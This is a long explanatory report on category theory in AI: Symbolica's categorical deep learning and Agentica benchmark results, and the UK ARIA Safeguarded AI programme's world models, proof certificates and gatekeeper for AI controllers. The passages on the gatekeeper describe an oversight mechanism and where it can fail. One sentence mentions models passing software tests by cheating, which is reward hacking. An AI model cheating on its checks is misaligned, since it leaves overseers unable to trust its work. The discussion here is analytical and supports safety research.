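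The plan was based on *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), a paper with six authors, two of whom worked at Symbolica and four at Google DeepMind. A neural network's architecture is its design before training, meaning which calculations it performs and where it uses each weight.

Engineers can describe a network's architecture by stating a constraint, for example that it should recognise a cat anywhere in a picture, or by writing out the calculations step by step in a toolkit such as PyTorch. Geometric deep learning, an earlier theory, derives some calculations from constraints, but only when the constraint is a symmetry, such as a shift or a rotation. It is hard to check whether a program written in a toolkit satisfies a constraint. Gavranović and colleagues wanted one theory to cover both kinds of description.

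Their smallest example has two pixels. A layer takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns two numbers. If it only multiplies and adds, it has four weights:

- first output: a·x₁ + b·x₂
- second output: c·x₁ + d·x₂

Suppose the order of the inputs must not matter. If the inputs change places, the first output becomes a·x₂ + b·x₁, and this must equal a·x₁ + b·x₂ for every pair of inputs. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 shows that b must equal a. In the same way, d must equal c. The layer can therefore compute only a·(x₁ + x₂) and c·(x₁ + x₂). With a = 2, c = 5 and inputs of 3 and 4, it returns 14 and 35, and it returns the same numbers for 4 and 3. The constraint has reduced four weights to two and shown the programmer which weights to share. (Gavranović and colleagues add that the two outputs must be the same, but their own equations allow different multiples of the sum.)

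In the theory, a monad collects the relevant operations and the rules for combining them. Here the operations are swapping and doing nothing, and two swaps cancel out. An algebra specifies what the operations do to particular data. In the input algebra, a swap exchanges the two numbers, and in the output algebra, it changes nothing. A homomorphism is a map from one algebra to another that gives the same result whether one applies an operation before or after the map. A layer that ignores the order of its inputs is exactly a homomorphism between these two algebras.

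Changing the output's algebra changes the layer. If swapping the inputs should also swap the outputs, the same definition requires a = d and b = c. For a longer row of pixels, with shifts instead of swaps, the definition gives the convolutional layer, the standard building block of image recognition.

Geometric deep learning could already do all this. The new theory also covers operations that are irreversible or that change the kind of thing they act on, such as adding an item to the front of a list. Suppose a network reads a list from last item to first and keeps a running state that starts at 0. At each step, it adds the new item to half the old state. For the list (4, 2), the state becomes 2 + 0 = 2 and then 4 + 1 = 5. The homomorphism condition requires that adding 4 to the front of (2) and then running the network give the same result as running it on (2) and then taking one more step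 with 4, and here both give 5.

Programmers call such a calculation a fold, and when the step contains trainable weights, the fold is a simple recurrent neural network. Once a designer chooses the starting state and the rule for a single step, only one map from lists satisfies the condition, so those choices determine the rest of the network. Replacing lists with trees gives recursive neural networks, which combine the results from two branches at every fork.

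The number one half is a weight in this example, and the network uses it at every step, which engineers call weight tying. Gavranović and colleagues model this by treating weights as part of each map, as in the forward half of a parametrised lens, and by adding maps between sets of weights, such as one that copies a weight into two places. They prove that the rules for copying and discarding weights follow from their general definition, so a designer doesn't have to add them by hand.

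### What the paper left untested

The paper supports its theory by deriving familiar designs from a common definition. It reports no experiment in which Symbolica or DeepMind trained a network designed this way and compared it with a transformer. VentureBeat wrote that the paper showed how the approach "could supersede" geometric deep learning. That is fair in the sense that the new theory includes geometric deep learning as a special case, but a more general theory doesn't necessarily produce better networks.

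The paper also leaves unproved a conjecture in its appendix that would connect single-step networks to complete ones in general. Gavranović and colleagues credit the basic link between data structures and recurrent networks to a 2015 essay by the researcher Chris Olah. They hoped that networks could learn to produce only well-typed programs, which never apply an operation to the wrong kind of data. They also hoped to specify what kinds of argument a network may use to reach a conclusion, which they called "the right path to AI compliance and safety".

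The approach requires knowing the structure of a task in advance. That is easy for a shuffled set of numbers, but nobody has a complete list of the operations that matter in an English conversation. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on choosing the right category to work in. Building in a constraint may also be unnecessary if a large model can learn it from examples. In his comments on Baez's post, Gavranović conceded that transformers learn some symmetries in training, but cited studies in which they failed at structured recursion, where a procedure calls itself on smaller parts of the problem. Those failures are evidence of a real problem, but they don't show that his approach solves it.

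Academics have continued to develop the theory. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) uses the same category of maps with weights and adds a way to translate logical theories into network designs. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) covers universal approximation, which is whether a type of network can approximate any function of a given kind as closely as desired. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) is about implementing the algebra of deep learning in working code.

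### Hiring and departures

Symbolica advertised six positions for category theorists in April 2024 and was hiring in the UK and Australia. It wanted experts in category theory with a strong interest in deep learning, or vice versa. On the Category Theory Zulip forum, Gavranović invited anyone unsure about applying to ask him. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), Morgan hired Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, who co-founded the Strathclyde group, because Gavranović and Lessard suggested them.

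Baez also gives the only public account of how this ended. He writes that Morgan never fully accepted category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan dismissed some of the category theorists and another resigned. Baez does not say who was dismissed and who resigned, and he says non-disclosure agreements keep them from discussing it publicly.

Baez did not work at Symbolica and many of the people he writes about are his friends, so his account is second-hand and gives one side of the story. Morgan does not seem to have answered it publicly. The researchers' own statement dates from April 2024, before the split, and describes a company committed to their approach. It does support one detail, that the company had started with hypergraphs and the research leads considered that method a failure. If Morgan disagreed, they were bound to argue about how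 to spend the new money.

### Agentica

The posts listed on Symbolica's blog date from December 2025 to March 2026, and all of them are about a product called Agentica. The first introduced a software development kit for programmers who build AI agents. In *Introducing Agentica* (Symbolica, 2026), the company launched a version for people who don't write code. A user describes a task in plain English, connects accounts such as email, and leaves the agent running. The examples include tracking flats for rent in San Francisco and finding sales of designer clothes in London.

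Agentica adds a harness to "off-the-shelf models" from other companies. A harness is the software around a model that determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what it keeps in memory. Many harnesses let a model choose from a fixed set of tools, but an Agentica agent works in a live Python session, where it can write and run code, keep the results in memory, and start other agents and pass them whatever data they need.

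#### The ARC-AGI-2 score

Symbolica tested the SDK on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. An agent might guess that the rule is to mirror the grid, write a Python function for it, and run it on the examples. If the function gets one example wrong, the agent can compare the output with the correct grid, see that only the red squares should move, and correct the code. It can also ask another agent to test a different guess at the same time.

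*SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (Symbolica, 2026) reports results on the 120 public puzzles. The agent itself was 350 lines of Python. It had two attempts at each puzzle and could start up to nine helpers per attempt.

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
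| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

The 59.81% for GPT-5.2 alone covers only 107 puzzles, and the score falls to 53.33% if the other 13 count as failures. Agentica helped in every case, but the model mattered more. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the score by about 51 points without Agentica, while adding Agentica to Opus 4.6 raised it by about 6. Symbolica also compares its GPT-5.2 result with the 68.33% scored by another team's Python harness, which had no helper agents. The two results differ by about two puzzles out of 120, which suggests that most of the improvement came from letting the model run code.

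#### The ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (Symbolica, 2026) reports that Agentica with Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the 25 public games on the day of the benchmark's release, for $1,005. It passed 113 of the 182 levels and completed seven games. The score is lower than the share of levels passed because it also depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people. Opus 4.6 without a harness, at a higher effort setting, scored 0.25% and cost $8,900.

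Symbolica itself calls the 36.08% "unverified", and it isn't comparable with the scores on the official leaderboard. Symbolica ran the test on public games, which its engineers could study beforehand, while ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests systems on unpublished games. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, lairv pointed out that the harness did not qualify for the official leaderboard, but added that Symbolica said it was not specific to ARC-AGI. A user whose name matches the account of François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read its prompts. If the prompts contain advice on how such games work, part of the 36% is due to the engineers who wrote that advice. The ARC-AGI-2 result has the same weakness in a milder form, since Symbolica also ran that test itself on public puzzles.

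Tested systems have since scored much higher. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on a standard harness. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000 and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. NVIDIA reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. That figure is NVIDIA's own claim, but it supports Symbolica's point that a harness can make a big difference.

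ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This resembles the reasoning with explicit rules that Morgan wanted in 2022 and doubted that bigger models alone would provide. It weakens the case that such reasoning requires an architecture derived from category theory, although we can't tell from it whether Astra's ability comes from its size, its training or its design.

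### How much category theory is in the product

In August 2026, Symbolica still described itself on its website as a pioneer in applying category theory and type theory to a "symbolic reasoning engine", and claimed that Agentica uses "types and composition, two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory". The software does use both. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, for example, the agent had to return an object of a fixed type containing a piece of code and an explanation, and agents could pass typed objects to one another. But programmers used types and composed programs long before they heard of category theory, and most programming languages support both. The post on ARC-AGI-2 explains the agent in detail without mentioning category theory.

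The connection would be stronger if Symbolica had derived an architecture in the way the position paper describes, or proved a theorem that guarantees something about what Agentica's agents will do. On its website, Symbolica describes "category-theoretic architectures" with provable properties in the present tense, but also says that a general reasoning engine still requires "several fundamental breakthroughs". The four projects it featured on its code-sharing page in April 2026 were two SDKs, a server and the ARC solver, all for use with existing models. Symbolica may be continuing its research privately, but it has not shown such an architecture publicly.

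Investors also backed the same sort of product without category theory. Poetiq (2026), a company that builds agents on top of other firms' models, announced $45.8 million of seed funding in January 2026 after a record score on ARC-AGI-2. It attributed the score to a system that repeatedly improves its own agents. Symbolica's move from architectures to harnesses may have been a sensible business decision, but the company's success would no longer be a test of categorical deep learning.

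Kodamai uses category theory more directly in its marketing. It claims its agents are "provably correct" because software checks every output against a typed interface before passing it on. Its first business customer is First Mills, a Saudi flour company. Such a check can catch an order with a missing quantity or a date in the wrong place. It can't catch an order for 500 tonnes of wheat when the mill needs 50, since both are valid quantities, unless someone has also written a rule about stock levels. Kodamai's press release contains no independent test.

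### Other employers

Several companies employ category theorists for narrower tasks. Baez's February 2025 list includes Conexus AI, a data integration company that David Spivak founded and Ryan Wisnesky leads. The company also uses category theory to check the output of language models. SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, employs Tai-Danae Bradley, who has applied category theory to language. VERSES, whose chief scientist is the neuroscientist Karl Friston, hired Toby St. Clere Smithe and Marco Perin to work on approximate Bayesian inference. In the comments, Smithe added PlantingSpace, where Alexis Toumi works, and Hellas.ai, a start-up that uses Paul Wilson's lens-based software for computing derivatives. Ghani, Hedges and several of their former Strathclyde colleagues appear on the list under Glaive, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a nonprofit that designs programming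 languages based on category theory with support from ARIA.

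## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme as a funder

The British public funder ARIA funds work on category theory because it wants people to be able to prove what an AI system will and won't do, whereas Symbolica's investors hoped the theory would produce better AI models. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and has run since mid-2024. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter, designed the programme and was its first director.

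Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's founding thesis, starts from the weaknesses of testing. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. This can reveal problems, but testers learn little if they find none, because users will ask other questions and build software that calls the model repeatedly in ways nobody tested. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst possible output, is slow and can't cover everything either. ARIA quoted Dalrymple on its website as saying, "When stakes are high, promising test results aren't enough." He wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions and sets an upper limit on the probability of harm.

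### From world model to gatekeeper

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to run the pump that fills a town's tank. Dalrymple's plan has four steps.

The first is the world model, an explicit mathematical model of the environment in which the AI will act. The tank holds 100 units of water and starts the day with 80. Each hour the town uses between 10 and 20 units, and the pump can add up to 20. The pump has a 1 percent chance each hour, independent of the other hours, of failing and adding nothing. The model includes a known probability for pump failure but only a range for the town's demand. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could handle both kinds of uncertainty, because people often know the limits of a quantity without knowing how likely each value is.

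The second step is the specification, a formal statement of what counts as safe enough. Here it could require that the tank have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of running dry within 24 hours. Dalrymple's example also compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so that it counts only harm the AI caused. But if "doing nothing" means leaving the pump off, the town empties the tank within eight hours anyway, and no controller would count as having caused a dry tank. The company would have to compare the AI with its existing controller instead.

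In the third step an AI system looks for a proof. Suppose the proposed controller adds 20 units every hour, or less if the tank is nearly full. While the pump works, it can replace all the water the town uses, and each failure lowers the level by at most 20, so the tank can't run dry with fewer than four failures. There are 10,626 ways to choose four hours out of 24, and the chance that the pump fails in all four hours of any particular set is 1 in 100 million. The chance of four or more failures is therefore at most 10,626 in 100 million, or about 1 in 9,400, which meets the specification.

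The AI provides this argument as a certificate, a record that a simple program can check. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking this one takes a few comparisons and one multiplication. Dalrymple could therefore leave the search for proofs to powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands, provided the checker was small enough for people to verify.

The fourth step is the gatekeeper, which lets the controller run only if its certificate passes. Suppose the AI proposes to save electricity by keeping the tank at 40 units. At that level, two failures could empty it, and with high demand the chance of two or more failures in a day is about 2.4 percent. No valid certificate exists for this plan, so the gatekeeper would reject it and switch to a backup controller. Dalrymple accepted that the backup would do its ordinary job less well, as long as it was safe in a wider range of situations.

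He divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to overcome a particular doubt:

- TA1, scaffolding, would build the languages and software for models, specifications and certificates. Sceptics doubted that anyone could formally specify real-world safety.
- TA2, machine learning, would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Sceptics doubted that such controllers could compete with ordinary AI.
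- TA3, applications, would put a controller to work in a field such as electricity grids or clinical trials. Sceptics doubted that anyone would use it.

ARIA required TA1 work to be open source so that everyone could use the results. TA2 would have been secret. Dalrymple warned that a method for making AI meet any specification would also help people with harmful specifications, so he wanted a single British institution to do TA2 under strict security.

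### Why he wanted category theory

Dalrymple asked for a "meta-ontology", a framework in which experts and AI assistants could build many kinds of model and connect them, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist in the world. In support, he cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that people should build into AI systems only general methods for capturing it.

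Engineers already have such frameworks, but each suits only some systems. Differential equations, for example, describe a filling tank better than a queue of lorries. Dalrymple wanted to unify modelling languages including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, probabilistic models and hybrid systems, which combine gradual change with sudden jumps. He also wanted models of different subjects to work together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for power in a model of the electricity grid.

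Categorical systems theory addresses this problem, and Dalrymple cites Myers's book on the subject for the kind of composition he had in mind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann adds that graphs, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one framework can hold them. Specifications also benefit, because a condition such as "the tank is empty" has an exact meaning in the model when one language describes both the condition and the tank.

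Dalrymple's list also includes open games, under Markov processes, so the central object of categorical cybernetics was within the programme's original scope. Large language models are on the list too, as a type of probabilistic program.

Category theory had a smaller role in the proofs, for which Dalrymple planned to combine machine learning with certificates that control theorists already used. But he asked whether proofs that the parts of a system are safe could be assembled into a proof for the whole. Capucci and Myers address that question in their work on assume-guarantee reasoning, presented at the 2026 conference.

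### A correct proof about the wrong world

The calculation for the tank assumes that pump failures are independent, but a power cut could stop the pump for half a day and empty the tank even if demand were low. If that happens on one day in 200, the tank runs dry on at least 0.5 percent of days, which is 47 times the certified limit and five times what the specification allows. The main objection to the approach is that a correct proof can rest on a wrong world model, as it does here. The problem is more serious for epidemics or markets, which nobody can describe as exactly as a tank.

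Dalrymple expected the doubt and gave TA1 the task of answering it with a working tool. He also built several safeguards into the plan.

People must audit the world model, which is why it has to be readable. An experienced water engineer would probably ask about power cuts.

A more cautious model makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the modellers keep the 1 percent chance of failure in each hour but stop assuming that the hours are independent, the average is still 0.24 failures a day. If more than 6 percent of days (0.24 ÷ 4) had four or more failures, those days alone would push the average above 0.24. The chance of four or more failures in a day is therefore at most 6 percent for any pattern of failures, including those caused by power cuts. That is 60 times what the specification allows, so the gatekeeper would refuse the controller until the company bought a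 larger tank or a second pump.

As a last safeguard, software compares incoming data with the model while the system runs and raises an alarm if they don't fit. According to the original model, the pump should fail two hours in a row on only about one day in 430. If it does, staff have a reason to doubt the model and at least two more hours to find a generator.

Dalrymple also restricted the applications to subjects that scientists already understand well and in which small initial errors don't ruin the prediction. This restriction weakens the objection for the planned demonstrations but excludes many of the situations in which people worry about advanced AI.

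These measures work best against errors that someone has anticipated or that develop slowly. They do little against fast-moving harms that the model omits. The guarantee is therefore conditional, but its conditions are written down and outsiders can challenge them, which is an advantage over a good test result. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

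### A plan for international agreement

Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would change how governments and companies compete. In his simplified model, two rivals each choose between racing ahead with unrestricted AI and using powerful AI only with guarantees. The outcome depends on how many years the safe route takes and what share of unrestricted AI's economic value it provides along the way.

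He thought people at the time expected the safe route to take 30 years and provide 3 percent of the value, in which case neither side would want to cooperate. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, each side would have good reason to cooperate as long as the other did. He believed the true figures after a successful programme would be 10 years and 20 percent. These numbers are his assumptions, and the model leaves out much of real politics, but they explain why he cared so much about demonstrating economic benefits, which had to persuade people who were not worried about AI risk.

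### The theory teams

ARIA first funded the theory part of TA1, which it calls TA1.1. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's introduction to the TA1.1 teams, they were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Dalrymple expected the teams to change direction often, perhaps monthly, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

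The titles or descriptions of 12 of the 22 projects mention categories, string diagrams or other tools of category theory. The table's "active" and "closed" labels come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which lists the projects as of August 2026. ARIA does not give amounts for individual projects in either place.

| Lead | Team members listed | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind, David Spivak, James Fairbanks | Double categorical systems theory | Active |
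| Matteo Capucci, independent | None | Logic for specifying systems | Active |
| Sam Staton, Oxford | Pedro Amorim, Elena Di Lavore, Younesse Kaddar, Jack Liell-Cock, Owen Lynch, Paolo Perrone, Mario Román, Ruben Van Belle | Categorical probability | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn | Diana Kessler | Petri nets with several modes | Active |
| Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn | Eigil Rischel | String diagrams for probabilistic logic | Active |
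| Nicola Gambino, Manchester | None | Profunctors, a generalisation of functors | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi, Pisa | None | Measuring how far systems differ in behaviour | Active |
| David Corfield, independent | None | Philosophy of applied category theory | Active |
| Jade Master and Zanzi Mihejevs, GLAIVE | André Videla, Dylan Braithwaite | A programming language for category theory | Closed |
| Ohad Kammar, Edinburgh | Justus Matthiesen, Jesse Sigal | A core language for random processes | Closed |
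| Fabio Zanasi, University College London | None | String diagrams for random processes | Closed |
| Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell | Robin Piedeleu, Noam Zilberstein | Reasoning about random distributed programs | Closed |

The other ten projects are about related mathematics and computer science:

- Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham study certificates for systems that involve chance.
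- Radu Calinescu at York is developing a general framework for building and checking stochastic models.
- Ekaterina Komendantskaya, at Southampton and Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey at Strathclyde are working on a logic for verifying machine learning.
- Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at Kent, and Alex Kavvos at Bristol, work on type theory and logic.
- Fernando Rosas at Sussex studies how much detail a world model needs.
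- Nobuko Yoshida at Oxford, Stefano Gogioso at the company Hashberg and Vanessa Kosoy at the nonprofit ALTER led the three closed projects in this group.

Capucci and Rischel, who wrote the founding paper of categorical cybernetics with Hedges and Gavranović, are on ARIA's list, but their two co-authors are not. Capucci leads one project and is a member of Komendantskaya and Atkey's project, and Rischel works with Sobocinski. None of the 22 project titles mentions lenses, games or feedback, so ARIA funded people from categorical cybernetics mainly to work on other things.

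The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) has closer ties to the Strathclyde group than any other organisation that ARIA funded under this heading, and several people from the group have joined it. Its ARIA project was to create a type theory in which programmers could write down categorical ideas, such as functors, exactly as mathematicians define them. Existing languages usually force programmers to leave out some of the conditions. The team planned to use the new language to develop the main theorems behind the programme, but ARIA had closed the project by early November 2025. The lab carried on. Master explains in *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, her appeal to donors on the charitable funding website Manifund, that she started GLAIVE for the first phase of Safeguarded AI and that it later won a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy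 to study machine-generated proofs. Braithwaite now manages it while he finishes his doctorate. Master has set up another organisation, Coherence Research, to work on Petri nets for the programme. It has £279,000 from ARIA, the only sum that any of these teams has itself made public. ARIA pays in arrears, so Master asked Manifund's donors for money to cover her bills until the payments arrive.

### Dropping the machine learning area

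ARIA had set aside £18 million for TA2, almost a third of the programme's budget, and planned to give it all to one nonprofit institution. In a first phase it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It then cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. He said that every frontier model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have most of the capabilities the new institution was supposed to develop, and that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer (CTO). The CTO suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

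The decision saved £18 million that ARIA might have spent on research that would soon be obsolete, but the teams that had worked on proposals for months lost out. ARIA moved the money to TA1, which Dalrymple wanted to extend to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He also hoped AI companies would train their models with the programme's tools. A model can sometimes pass a set of software tests by cheating, but cheating a proof checker is much harder because the proof must cover every case.

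Later evidence partly supports his forecast. Ammann cites an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch estimated that the same job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment shows that general models became very good at programming, but not that they can write a reliable world model of a power grid. Dei Vilkinsons, who runs the software company HASH, also thinks the cancelled research matters, and writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that HASH continues to invest in machine learning for world models.

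### What became of the theory teams

The theory work changed at about the same time. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post that Baez published on his blog on 20 November, Myers was originally supposed to integrate the formalisms of all the teams, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Dalrymple had recently cut off all but a few teams from the main project, and the others could "now do whatever they want". The project kept three parts:

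- a "categorical core", software for programming with ideas from category theory, by Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others;
- Myers and Libkind's double operadic theory of systems (DOTS);
- example applications, including Master's work on Petri nets.

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to explain the whole design in a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026. Baez, who had talked to several participants but was not involved, apologised in advance for any errors.

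ARIA's account sounds different. When it announced the change of director, some time between late November 2025 and May 2026, it wrote that there were "no changes to TA1 Creator contracts, funding, or objectives" ("Creators" is ARIA's word for the people it funds). The announcement is on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, as it stood in June 2026.

Both accounts can be true. Baez doesn't write that any team lost its money, and a team that may do whatever it wants presumably still has a grant. ARIA described the effect of the new director's appointment, which came after the events in Baez's post. But ARIA's word "objectives" is generous if most of the teams no longer contributed to the common design.

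ARIA still labelled 15 of the 22 projects as active in August 2026, far more than "a few", which suggests that funding mostly continued. The cut that Baez describes may not have caused the seven closures. An ARIA page from 6 November 2025, two weeks before his post, already listed the projects of GLAIVE, Kosoy, Yoshida and Silva as closed. ARIA has not said whether the closed projects ended early or reached the end of their contracts.

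ARIA's labels are an imperfect guide to which teams outside the programme's three main parts were still involved, and they don't show what those teams were working on. Strathclyde's list of grants gives 2025 as the last year of Atkey's project, which ARIA still marked as active in August 2026. People can also stay in the programme after their project closes. Master's project at GLAIVE closed, but she reported in autumn 2026 that ARIA had continued her Petri net work into the programme's third phase and that she had brought in two more specialists. HASH's software already uses one of her team's methods. In September, ARIA (2026) said the programme was investing in the kind of Petri net she studies.

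### A new director and a turn to cybersecurity

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. She had helped run the programme since before it began, and had previously founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists.

In the second thesis, published on 20 May, Ammann (2026) abandons a central part of the first one's strategy. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple had wanted to show governments and companies a safe way to use powerful AI, so that they could agree to use only that one. Ammann assumes that other people will use powerful AI without a gatekeeper, and she aims to protect important systems from the consequences.

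ARIA gave a related reason for cancelling the next round of TA3, which would have funded controllers for physical systems such as power grids. The original plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make the most dangerous AI models openly available, which ARIA considers refuted. If attackers can get a powerful model elsewhere, a gatekeeper on one company's model won't stop them. ARIA let the existing TA3 projects finish and considered extending a few of the best. One of them was HASH's work on medicine supply chains, for which the company interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. HASH now also leads the part of TA1 that deals with how people work with the tools.

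Cybersecurity also suits formal verification better than most subjects. Dalrymple pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and that AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, had already shown that verified software, including a small operating system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive at around the time of the change.

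The objection about bad world models is weaker here, because a program's code determines much of its behaviour. Engineers have to guess less about how a firewall works than about how a town uses water. They still have to make assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do, and a proof doesn't cover an attack that breaks those assumptions.

Ammann also renumbered the areas. TA1 is now called "tooling", and TA2 now means applications instead of machine learning. She still lists energy, transport and scientific models as later applications.

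### The 2026 call

In its first call under the new plan, ARIA asked how ambitious a security-critical system people can verify today with the help of AI. "Blue teams" could apply to build verified software, and a "red team" could apply to attack it. The call closed on 1 July 2026.

By 3 December, ARIA had not named any winners on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, and was still promising an announcement "in the coming months". It had meanwhile opened another call, this time only for blue teams. The call has no fixed closing date, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. The chosen teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red-teaming partner will attack each system they build. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects through this call and may choose none in a given quarter.

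The short cycles leave more room for corrections than the original plan did, because a failed attack or broken proof will show up within weeks. But when ARIA published this version of the page, the programme had about a year left and the public still couldn't tell which systems would be verified.

### After 2027

Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027, and Master gives November as the date. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some left for applications. Ammann had not decided whether to open another applications call in 2027.

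Ammann had also not settled who will look after the open source tools. She lists maintenance, documentation and standards as open questions. Her plan depends on answering them, because she expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. HASH has a commercial reason to maintain the parts it uses in its own products, but the mathematical parts have no obvious maintainer.

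Some of the theorists are already looking for other funding. Master wrote that the theory of checking her Petri nets will still be unfinished in November 2027 and that she has begun to approach possible funders. At least a fifth of the Topos Institute's 2025 income came from government grants to its Oxford company, and the institute will have to replace much of that money.

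## The mathematics of systems that the UK programme paid for

When Dalrymple narrowed the programme's theory work in autumn 2025, he kept the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), by Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers. Corfield (2025) had already put DOTS at the centre of the programme's approach in a February talk, *Category-theoretic systems theory*, three months before Libkind and Myers released their paper.

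### Many languages for one water supply

Suppose a town wants a proof that its water tank won't run dry. An engineer would probably describe the water level with a differential equation, the pump's breakdowns with a Markov process and the repair crew's stock of spare parts with a Petri net. Each language has its own methods of proof. But the water level depends on the pump, and the pump depends on whether the crew has a spare part, so a proof in any one of these languages leaves out something that affects the water level.

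The engineer could translate everything into one language by hand. That works for one project, but every new language needs a new translation and a new argument that the translation hasn't changed the answer.

Libkind and Myers don't think people need to agree on what a system is. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, they use the term "systems theory" for any consistent set of answers to a few questions: what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces connect, and when one system simulates or simplifies another. They then prove results that hold for every systems theory of this kind. They also give recipes, which they call doctrines, for building three large families of them:

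- Systems that connect by feeding outputs into inputs, such as differential equations, state machines and Markov decision processes.
- Diagrams that connect by gluing shared pieces together, such as Petri nets.
- Systems that connect by sharing variables, as in the control theorist Jan Willems's approach, which describes a system by the ways its variables can behave together.

Myers (2025), in *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets*, a talk from that August, extended the recipes to several varieties of Petri net.

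### Interfaces, wirings, systems and maps

Two connected tanks can illustrate the parts of the framework. Tank 1 holds 8 units of water and drains into tank 2 at half its level per minute. Tank 2 holds 4 units and drains away at a quarter of its level per minute. So tank 1 is losing 4 units a minute, while tank 2 is gaining 4 and losing 1, a net gain of 3. The total is falling by 1 unit a minute.

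Tank 2's interface has an input, the water flowing in, and an output, the water flowing out. A wiring, which Libkind and Myers call an interaction, connects interfaces. Here the wiring is the pipe that carries tank 1's outflow into tank 2. A wiring has an inner side, facing the tanks, and an outer side, facing everything else. Applying the pipe to the two tanks produces a new system with its own interface, so an engineer can connect the pair to a third tank.

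A map compares two systems by sending each state of one to a state of the other in a way that is consistent with how both change over time. Tracking only the total in the two tanks doesn't give a map, because the total alone doesn't determine what happens next. With levels of 8 and 4 the total of 12 falls at 1, but with levels of 4 and 8 it falls at 2.

Counting the water in tank 1 twice does work. Let y = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two levels. It starts at 20 and changes at 2 × (−4) + 3 = −5, so it falls at a quarter of its value. The same ratio holds at any levels, since 2 × (−0.5x₁) + 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ = −0.25(2x₁ + x₂). If nothing outside observes the tanks, the formula for y is a map from the two-tank system to a single imaginary tank that drains at a quarter of its level. In this theory, a trajectory is also a map, from a clock into the system under study, and a steady state is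 a map from a motionless system into it.

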